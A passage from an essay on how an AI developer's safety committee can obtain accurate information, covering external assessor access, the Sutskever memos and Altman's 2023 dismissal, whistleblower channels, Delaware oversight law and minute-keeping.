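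Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest published terms for reaching the SSC. Disagreements about access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI, and then to executives and the SSC. If that doesn't resolve them, Transluce can take its concerns to the committee directly. It will also give the SSC its complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the committee should learn things from these findings that the public won't.

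Even a complete report can be based on incomplete access, because OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on any request for more material. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but the SSC shouldn't wait for publication. It could ask for the list of refusals every week, while there is still time to act on them.

On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. OpenAI may have good security reasons for each limit. But if the assessors finish without an answer, the committee could truthfully be told that "Apollo found no evidence of a problem" and would learn very little from it.

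Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the pilot, says that such assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The SSC could help give the findings influence by naming the questions an assessor must answer before the committee will approve a particular release. Executives who wanted the release would then have a reason to give the assessor access to the systems.

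### How Sutskever's memos reached the board

In autumn 2023 OpenAI's outside directors got their most important information about Altman from another director, Ilya Sutskever, who was also the company's chief scientist. In an October 2025 deposition for the Musk case, Sutskever said that the outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had asked him to put his concerns in writing. He compiled a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying, and another memo about the company's president, Greg Brockman. Most of the screenshots in the Altman memo came from Mira Murati.

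Sutskever sent the memos to the three directors as disappearing emails because he was afraid they would leak. He did not send the first memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. He testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman.

Sutskever sat on the board and needed nobody's permission to write to the other directors. If he felt he had to write to them secretly, an ordinary engineer would presumably have found it much harder to contact them.

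Secrecy also made the information less reliable. Sutskever relied heavily on Murati and did not check some of her claims with the people they were about. In the deposition, he said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. He also called the board's process rushed and its members inexperienced.

The board dismissed Altman on November 17, and he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal that the directors felt they could not show staff their evidence because it would have exposed Murati as a source. So the directors could not defend their decision with the information they had obtained by promising confidentiality. Sutskever lost his seat on the board and left the company the following May.

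A safety committee needs to settle that problem before it accepts any documents. It can promise to protect the source's name, but it should also start collecting the same facts from records it can quote. In this case, the directors could have asked for the Slack messages themselves, or spoken to Jason Kwon about the disputed safety review.

### Confidential reporting at OpenAI

An employee who copied Sutskever's method today might break OpenAI's rules, because its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives "using non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct in keeping business records. A company needs such a rule to preserve evidence, but the rule makes it more important for employees to have an approved way to reach the committee.

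OpenAI has had an anonymous Integrity Line since April 2024. OpenAI says its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some issues may also go to the board's audit committee. The line therefore protects the employee's identity but doesn't bypass management. OpenAI's description of the line doesn't mention the SSC, so a report about a hidden test result would reach the SSC only if somebody in those teams or on the audit committee passed it on.

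California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills the gap. It requires large AI developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The company doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. Since the SSC's chair receives the information regularly given to the corporation's board, these reports should reach the SSC too, but a quarterly summary may arrive after the model has been released. The committee should ask for an address where staff can send reports directly to its own secretary.

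### The letter from three dismissed researchers

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote their October 2026 letter a week after OpenAI dismissed them. They addressed it to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. All three had worked on parts of the company's safety research that involved outsiders. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had also taken part in that investigation and was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases.

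The letter doesn't set out OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, but the denials in it show which accusations the three thought they had to answer:

- *Leaking.* They say they were not the source of a story in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and that the story damaged their own work.
- *Dealing with outsiders.* They believe they stayed within their jobs. The rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still taking shape, and Balesni says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
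- *An executive's email.* Wang had permission to use the account for recruiting. According to the letter, she had asked for the access to end, IT staff failed to remove it, and she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.
- *A board-level memo.* They mention rumours that they had shared one, and say that nobody at OpenAI ever raised this with them.

A company can have good reasons to dismiss people who share confidential material, and may know things that former employees leave out. But the SSC could check most of this without relying on either side's word. If Wang asked IT to remove her access, there is probably a dated record of the request. Balesni's managers can say what he told them, and OpenAI can show the committee the rules on outside contacts that applied at the time. If those rules were as unclear as the three say, that would be useful for the committee to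 know, regardless of who was right about the dismissals.

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise of embedded assessors, to preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and to tell staff plainly how they may work with outside safety organisations. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside assessors much less access. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the next month. The access is narrower than Altman had promised, but nobody has shown that the dismissals were the reason.

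Even slight fear of the kind the three described can cost a committee a lot of information. Suppose ten employees know about a serious problem and each would report it with a probability of 20%. The chance that the committee hears from at least one of them is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

If a colleague's dismissal leaves each person with only a 5% chance of speaking up, the chance that the committee hears from at least one of them falls to about 40%. When only two people know, it falls from 36% to 10%. The real figures are unknown, but fear probably spreads through a team and silences people together, which would make the committee even more likely to hear nothing.

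### Protecting sources without undermining executives

An employee can face retaliation for speaking to the committee even if no member reveals their name. If only two people know about a retest and the chair asks an executive about it, the executive can work out who talked. It would be better for the chair to request every retest since March. The response would take longer to read, but it would give the committee a record it can use, and the request wouldn't point to any one employee.

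The committee could also ask for notice before the company dismisses anyone who has briefed it in the past year. The committee shouldn't be able to veto the dismissal, because an employee who has behaved badly could then get protection by asking for a meeting. Notice would still let the chair ask for the reasons while the employee has access to the records.

Executives may object that extra channels will leak the company's secrets, and each new reader is indeed another person who could lose a document or give it to a competitor. A secure reading room reduces this risk, as it does for evidence packages. Closing the channels may not reduce it much, because employees who can't reach the committee can still call a journalist, as Haugen did.

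They may also say that the committee will hear only from people with grievances. The committee should expect some complaints to be wrong or unfair, and treat each one as a reason to look for records. Once it has copies of the records, it should let the executive reply before it reaches a conclusion. Sutskever feared that Altman would change the directors' minds if he found out too early, and copying the records first makes that much less likely.

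Too many reports would be a problem for a part-time committee. If 200 arrive in a year and members spend an hour on each, they would spend about four hours a week on them, mostly on disputes about pay or managers. The committee's secretary can send those elsewhere and pass on the ones about safety. Members should still see a list with one line for each report the secretary removed, because otherwise the secretary, like management, would control what they hear.

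The objection about authority is harder to answer. Staff who dislike a decision may try to get the committee to reverse it, and executives who feel that directors are investigating them may share less, as the friendly-board argument predicts. Members can limit the damage by asking staff questions without giving them instructions. They can also meet staff privately every month, whether or not anything is wrong. Some executives will resent even this, but a committee that can stop the release of a dangerous model should accept their resentment, because their goodwill is of little use to it if only they know what information it isn't getting.

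## Judging afterwards whether a committee was misled

A committee with its own sources of information will eventually learn something that contradicts what executives told it. Members should leave the question of whether somebody lied until last, although they will want to know at once. It is the hardest question to answer, and an honest mistake can do as much damage as a lie.

### The order of an inquiry

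Suppose the committee approved the invented release on June 26, after reading that the model had succeeded in nine of thirty break-ins. In August a member hears about the retest with fourteen. The inquiry could take five steps:

1. Fix the date of the decision, which here is June 26. If the committee never voted because nobody told it about a launch, use the last day on which it could still have objected.
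2. Collect everything the committee received by that date, including slides, messages and spoken answers. Each member should also write down what they believed at the time, before the members compare memories.
3. Find out what each executive knew on that date, and how they knew it.
4. Ask whether the missing information could have changed the vote or the members' questions.
5. Ask whether anyone meant to mislead the committee.

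People often skip the third step by saying that "the company knew". Suppose an engineer finished the retest on June 18, her manager read the result on June 20, the chief executive gave the committee a false figure on June 26, and the chief executive opened the manager's message on June 27. The chief executive didn't know the figure was false when presenting it, so the manager is the person to question. But if the launch was on June 30, the inquiry should also ask why the chief executive didn't correct the figure in the three days before the launch.

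The fourth step is to ask what *could* have changed, because by August every member will be sure they would have voted against the release. Delaware's Supreme Court used a similar test in 2020, in *City of Fort Myers v. Haley*. John Haley, the chief executive of the consulting firm Towers Watson, had negotiated a merger without telling his board about a proposal to pay him far more at the merged company. The court asked whether a reasonable director would have thought the proposal important, and let the shareholders' suit go ahead. The shareholders did not have to show that the board would have rejected the merger. By this standard the fourteen break-ins clearly matter, since the danger mark was twelve. A retest that found ten might have prompted a question about the tools, but probably nothing more.

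Direct evidence of intent is rare, but a pattern of omissions can help. Suppose staff produced thirty results in a year, twenty reassuring and ten worrying, and six never reached the committee, five of them worrying. There are 593,775 ways to pick six results out of thirty, and only 5,250 of them, about 0.9%, include five or more worrying ones. The omissions therefore probably had something to do with what the results were. This doesn't prove deceit, because staff may have held back the bad results while they checked them, or a manager may have dreaded discussing them.

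### The accusations against Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. An inquiry into that charge has to examine each alleged incident separately, although people tend to argue about it as a single question.

Tasha McCauley confirmed six of them in her deposition, quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). Four are the ChatGPT launch, the India test, the three GPT-4 features and the legal department's supposed exemption for GPT-4 Turbo. The other two are that Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board, and that he falsely claimed McCauley had said Helen Toner should obviously leave the board. McCauley said yes to a list that a lawyer read out, so the descriptions are mostly the lawyer's.

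In the ChatGPT and India cases, the complaint is that Altman stayed silent, whereas in the case of the GPT-4 features he is supposed to have told the directors something untrue. He made the remark about GPT-4 Turbo to Mira Murati, and the directors saw it later in screenshots. If it was false, it misled an executive, and it is evidence about his honesty more than about what the board knew.

The same is true of much of Ilya Sutskever's memo about Altman. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Later pages alleged that he had told Sutskever and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run, and that he had subtly retaliated against Murati for criticising him. The memo also stated that Y Combinator,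 the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he did not check it with Lightcap. (Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, has denied that it fired Altman.)

The memo named people the directors might want to talk to, including the OpenAI researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had talked to them. He also didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. The directors seem to have collected accusations and then judged Altman's character without first establishing what he had known about each event.

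The directors might reply that they were judging a pattern. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", but a pattern concerning Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley told the court the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". A board can reasonably dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, even if it can't prove a single lie. But six weak accusations don't make a strong case if most come from the same person, and Murati was the source of a large share of Sutskever's evidence.

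### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The dispute over the OpenAI Startup Fund is easier to examine because some of the facts are in public filings. The fund launched in late 2021 to invest in young AI companies, with money from Microsoft and other outside investors. According to Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024), it had $175 million in commitments by May 2023, and Altman, not OpenAI, legally owned it.

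This case is hard to date because nobody has identified a vote that was distorted by the board not knowing Altman owned the fund. The best candidates are the occasions when the board treated him as an independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI. Toner testified that the other directors learned of his ownership by chance. People at a dinner asked Adam D'Angelo about the fund's structure, he emailed the board about it, and the answer came out in the replies.

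Altman obviously knew that he owned the fund. The directors could perhaps have known too, because Axios found his name in federal securities filings.

The importance of the fact depends partly on whether Altman had a financial stake in the fund. Toner said in her deposition that he did. OpenAI, quoted by Quartz, says the arrangement "involved no personal investment or financial interest from Sam", and Altman testified that he never received any money from it. Both sides could be using words carefully, since the owner of a fund may have a right to future fees or profits without having received any. The fund's partnership agreement would show whether Altman had such a right.

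OpenAI announced in 2019 that directors with a financial stake in its for-profit company could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. A stake in a separate fund may not have counted under that rule. Even without a financial stake, Altman controlled a fund whose companies received help from OpenAI's engineers. Axios asked whether he could have kept the fund if he had stayed fired. A careful director would have had questions about his control of it, so the ownership passes the fourth test even if it would not have changed any vote.

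As for intent, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted to start quickly and that putting the fund in Altman's name was the easiest way. At the trial, Altman said that he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity and that anyone else in the position would have faced a bad tax outcome, according to Elizabeth Lopatto on The Verge's live blog. The two explanations are compatible. Emails from 2021 would show whether anyone gave either reason at the time, and whether anyone suggested telling the board. Altman gave up ownership and control of the fund in a filing dated March 29, 2024, according to Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024).

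### Altman's denials and the WilmerHale review

Altman denies misleading anyone. Under cross-examination in May 2026, he refused to accept that the board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). When Musk's lawyer asked a second time whether Altman had misled people in business, he answered "I do not think so" (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). He also said the directors had refused to explain what they meant by a lack of candour when they dismissed him.

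OpenAI's own review partly supports him on that last point. A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023, and its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI reported in a March 2024 summary that the previous directors had acted within their discretion but too quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to answer their concerns. It also reported that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

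The summary of WilmerHale's review contains no finding on whether Altman was candid, though people on both sides cite it as if it did. WilmerHale found that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons, so the directors did believe Altman had not been candid, but they could have been wrong. The finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" doesn't clear him either, because a chief executive might mislead a board in ways that would justify dismissal without requiring it.

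The summary also seems to conflict with McCauley's testimony. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, but several of her six incidents involve safety reviews. The two could be reconciled if the directors were worried that they couldn't believe what Altman told them about safety, rather than that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous.

OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024)), so outsiders can't see what, if anything, WilmerHale concluded about each incident. Shivon Zilis, testifying for Musk, complained that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Toner and McCauley said in a joint statement that they had told the investigators "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after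 investigation* (2024)).

Some also doubt that the review was independent enough. Altman testified that he had returned on condition that the old board left and the new one "would work with me". McCauley worried that Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair, would favor Altman because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director. But Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or of Larry Summers, the other new director.

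A safety committee that commissions a review can avoid some of this uncertainty by giving the investigators written questions. "Was the statement about the three features true, and what had Altman read before he made it?" would have been more useful than a general question about the breakdown in trust. The committee should also decide before the work starts who will receive the full answers.

### Four explanations of the same events

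Witnesses and commentators have offered at least four explanations of why the directors knew so little. Different records would support each of them.

| Explanation | Evidence that fits | Records that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman deceived the board | Sutskever, Toner and McCauley describe a pattern | Messages showing that he knew the truth before he said something else |
| He avoided conflict | Murati testified that he told people what they wanted to hear | Contradictory promises on many subjects, including some where he had nothing to gain |
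| OpenAI was young and informal | OpenAI says it set up the fund the quickest way | Other executives who were just as careless, and good news that went missing as often as bad |
| The board was passive | Toner was used to knowing little | Minutes with few questions, and answers in papers that nobody read |

The explanation that the company was run informally is most plausible for the things Altman didn't tell the board. The blog post *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* concludes that he withheld information about the fund and the ChatGPT launch but did not lie about them. Another, *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, argues that not telling the board about ChatGPT would be a big deal only if it broke a rule or expectation the board had set, and nobody has produced one. This is a fair defence of Altman's intentions, but the directors still lacked the information, and they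 could have set such a rule themselves.

Informality explains omissions better than it explains false statements. An executive in a chaotic company may forget to mention a launch, but he doesn't say that a panel has approved three features unless he believes it, hopes it or wants others to believe it. Conflict avoidance is a better explanation of false statements, and it fits with Altman's admission in April 2026 that he had avoided conflict during the board dispute. But someone who avoids an argument by falsely saying that a feature has approval has still deceived the listener.

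A passive board could explain why the problem lasted so long. D'Angelo's email about the fund and Toner's request for the DSB's documents produced answers quickly, which suggests that more questions would have helped. The email and the request also show that at least two directors weren't passive by 2023.

On the public evidence, the directors very likely heard nothing in advance about ChatGPT and did not know who owned the fund. If Toner has described the DSB's documents correctly, Altman probably also told them something untrue about GPT-4, but it is still unclear whether he knew it was untrue. The most useful missing records are the DSB's own approvals, whatever the product team had told Altman about them, Altman's messages about the India test, and a first-hand account from Jason Kwon of what he said about GPT-4 Turbo.

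### What the Musk verdict decided

The trial did not answer these questions either, because the jury never reached the merits of the case. On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict the same day and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors found that he had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021 and so had missed a three-year limit, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

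So neither OpenAI nor Altman's critics can use the verdict to prove whether he was candid with his board. A verdict for Musk might not have settled the matter either. Musk claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and jurors could have agreed without deciding what the directors knew in 2022.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, told the jury that a board can't accept a chief executive's failure to give it complete and reliable information. His opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their factual claims, and the jury never decided whether they had.

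The trial's lasting value for anyone studying the dispute is the sworn testimony and accompanying documents. Murati, Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Altman have now all given accounts under oath, and later evidence could contradict any of those accounts.

### What Delaware law expects of directors and officers

OpenAI's nonprofit, its business corporation and Anthropic are all Delaware corporations. In cases where a board didn't know about a danger in time, Delaware courts have ruled on both the directors who lacked the information and the officers who had it.

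Directors who relied on a false report when making a decision have some protection. Section 141(e) of the state's corporation law says that a director or member of a board committee is "fully protected" when relying in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers and employees. The protection also covers reliance on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. In the invented example, a member who approved the release because of the report of nine break-ins would normally be protected, unless that member had heard about the fourteen. Trans Union's directors couldn't use the rule in *Van Gorkom* because nobody had given them a report they could reasonably rely on.

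Section 141(e) protects directors who receive reports, but directors also have a duty to make sure that reports reach them. This duty comes from a 1996 ruling about Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after the authorities accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Directors breach the duty if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. The courts treat such a failure as disloyalty to the company, so a company can't excuse its directors from paying damages for it, although it can excuse them for carelessness. For many years almost every such suit failed at an early stage.

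*Marchand v. Barnhill*, decided in 2019, was such a suit. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that makes little except ice cream, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. It recalled all its products, shut its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. Managers had received reports of contamination for some time, but the board's minutes contained no sign that they had passed these on. The board had no food safety committee, no rule that management must report on the subject and no regular time to discuss it. Directors had heard some good news about food safety, but not the reports that gave a very different picture. Delaware's Supreme Court held that this was enough for the case to go ahead.

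The *Boeing* ruling of 2021 followed the same reasoning. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A flight-control system had repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down after a faulty sensor reading. According to the court, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss the subject regularly, and had no procedure requiring management to report safety problems to it. After the first crash, more than three weeks passed before the directors held a call about it, and attendance was optional. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the main claims against the directors proceed.

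The judges in both cases were deciding only whether the suits could continue, so they took the shareholders' plausible allegations as true. Both suits then settled without a trial, for $60 million at Blue Bell and $237.5 million at Boeing. The rulings are still uncomfortable for a safety committee. Managers knew of the dangers and the directors didn't, but the directors couldn't defend themselves by saying nobody had told them, because they had never required anyone to.

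In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that corporate officers have a duty of oversight similar to the directors', in a case where McDonald's shareholders were suing David Fairhurst, its former head of human resources, for allegedly ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. An officer's duty is usually limited to their own part of the company, and it includes reporting serious warnings upward. The court dismissed the case a few weeks later, after finding that the claims against the directors failed, so it never decided whether Fairhurst had broken the duty. For an AI developer, the ruling suggests that an officer in charge of safety who learns of an alarming result can't just wait for the board to ask.

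Not every omission is unlawful. To hold an officer or director liable for poor oversight, a shareholder has to show bad faith, which requires much more than showing that the committee should have seen a second test result.

### Nonprofit boards and internal panels

These rules apply in principle to the directors of a Delaware nonprofit, including those on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). But a nonprofit has no shareholders, so a suit like Blue Bell's would usually have to come from a state attorney general, who has many other charities to supervise. Shareholders of OpenAI's business corporation could sue over failures by that corporation's own directors and officers.

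A further difficulty is that the SSC belongs to the nonprofit, but most people who brief it work for the corporation. Section 141(e) refers to reports from officers and employees of the director's own company, or from people the company has selected with reasonable care. A court might well accept that the corporation's engineers fit the second description. The nonprofit would be safer if it recorded whom it relies on for each subject and why it considers them competent.

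The duty to report upward may also not require officers to inform the SSC. An officer of the corporation who tells its board about a danger has probably done what the *McDonald's* ruling requires. Under the California memorandum, the information should then reach the SSC's chair, but only after it has reached that board. It would be clearer to write a duty to inform the SSC into the executives' contracts and the committee's charter.

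These cases apply less directly to internal panels, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Google DeepMind's safety councils. Members don't sit on these panels as directors, so neither section 141(e) nor the *Caremark* duty applies to them in that role. Members who are officers must report warnings in their own area. Ordinary employees must generally pass on information that they know their employer needs for the work they do, but an employer who didn't want to hear it is unlikely to enforce this duty. The company's own rules therefore have to provide most of the protection. They need to state that panel members may rely on test reports in good faith and that managers must not mislead the panel.

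### Minutes and other records

Blue Bell's minutes counted against its directors because they contained nothing about listeria. Many lawyers nevertheless prefer short minutes, since opponents can search long ones for an awkward remark. A safety committee can meet them halfway by recording statements of fact in detail and opinions only briefly. For the invented release, a useful entry would be:

"Ms Okafor asked whether any run had produced more than nine break-ins. Mr Lind said no. He was relying on the report of June 12 and had not asked the testers about later runs."

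If the fourteen turns up in August, the inquiry can learn from this entry what the committee heard, from whom, and on what basis. The entry also protects Lind if he was honestly mistaken. An entry reading "Management presented the test results and the committee discussed them" would do neither.

For each decision, the committee's secretary should keep:

- the exact papers each member received, in a form nobody can alter later, and the version of the model they describe
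- a note of every factual answer that members relied on, with the speaker's name and source
- questions that nobody could answer, who promised to find out, and when the answer came
- the vote, any conditions, and a sentence from each dissenting member who wants one
- a signed statement from the executive presenting the release that they know of no other result that could reasonably change the decision, with a list of the people they asked
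- later corrections, attached to the original paper without replacing it.

The signed statement is the most useful of these for judging intent. Executives who have to name the people they asked can't easily claim to have misunderstood the question. If they asked everyone and still got a wrong answer, the statement is good evidence that they were honest. Some will sign without reading, but an inquiry can still start with the people named.

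Members should check the draft minutes within a week, while they remember the meeting. Executives may correct their own statements, but the secretary should also keep the first draft, so that nobody can turn a definite answer into a vague one. When the committee meets without executives, it needs only a short note of the time, the people present and any decisions, because a full record would make members less willing to speak freely.

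The committee also needs a rule about messages. Sutskever's use of disappearing emails made his memos harder to leak, but it could also have left no record of what the directors had read before they dismissed Altman. Copies survived, but at Sutskever's deposition two years later, lawyers were still arguing over who had the memo about Brockman and whether it should be handed over. The committee can keep confidential documents in an encrypted archive that only the chair and secretary can open, rather than in anyone's inbox.

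A company that keeps poor records may still have to hand over its private messages. In 2025 Delaware limited the documents that shareholders can usually demand before they sue, mostly to formal ones such as minutes and board papers. But if a company has no minutes, a judge can order it to produce their functional equivalent, which may mean emails.

Finally, somebody other than management should keep a complete copy for longer than the models stay in use. Seven years would be a reasonable minimum. The nonprofit's directors could give the job to their own secretary or to an outside law firm. If an executive's staff hold the only copy, investigators will have to request evidence from the people they are investigating, and they won't know whether they received all of it.
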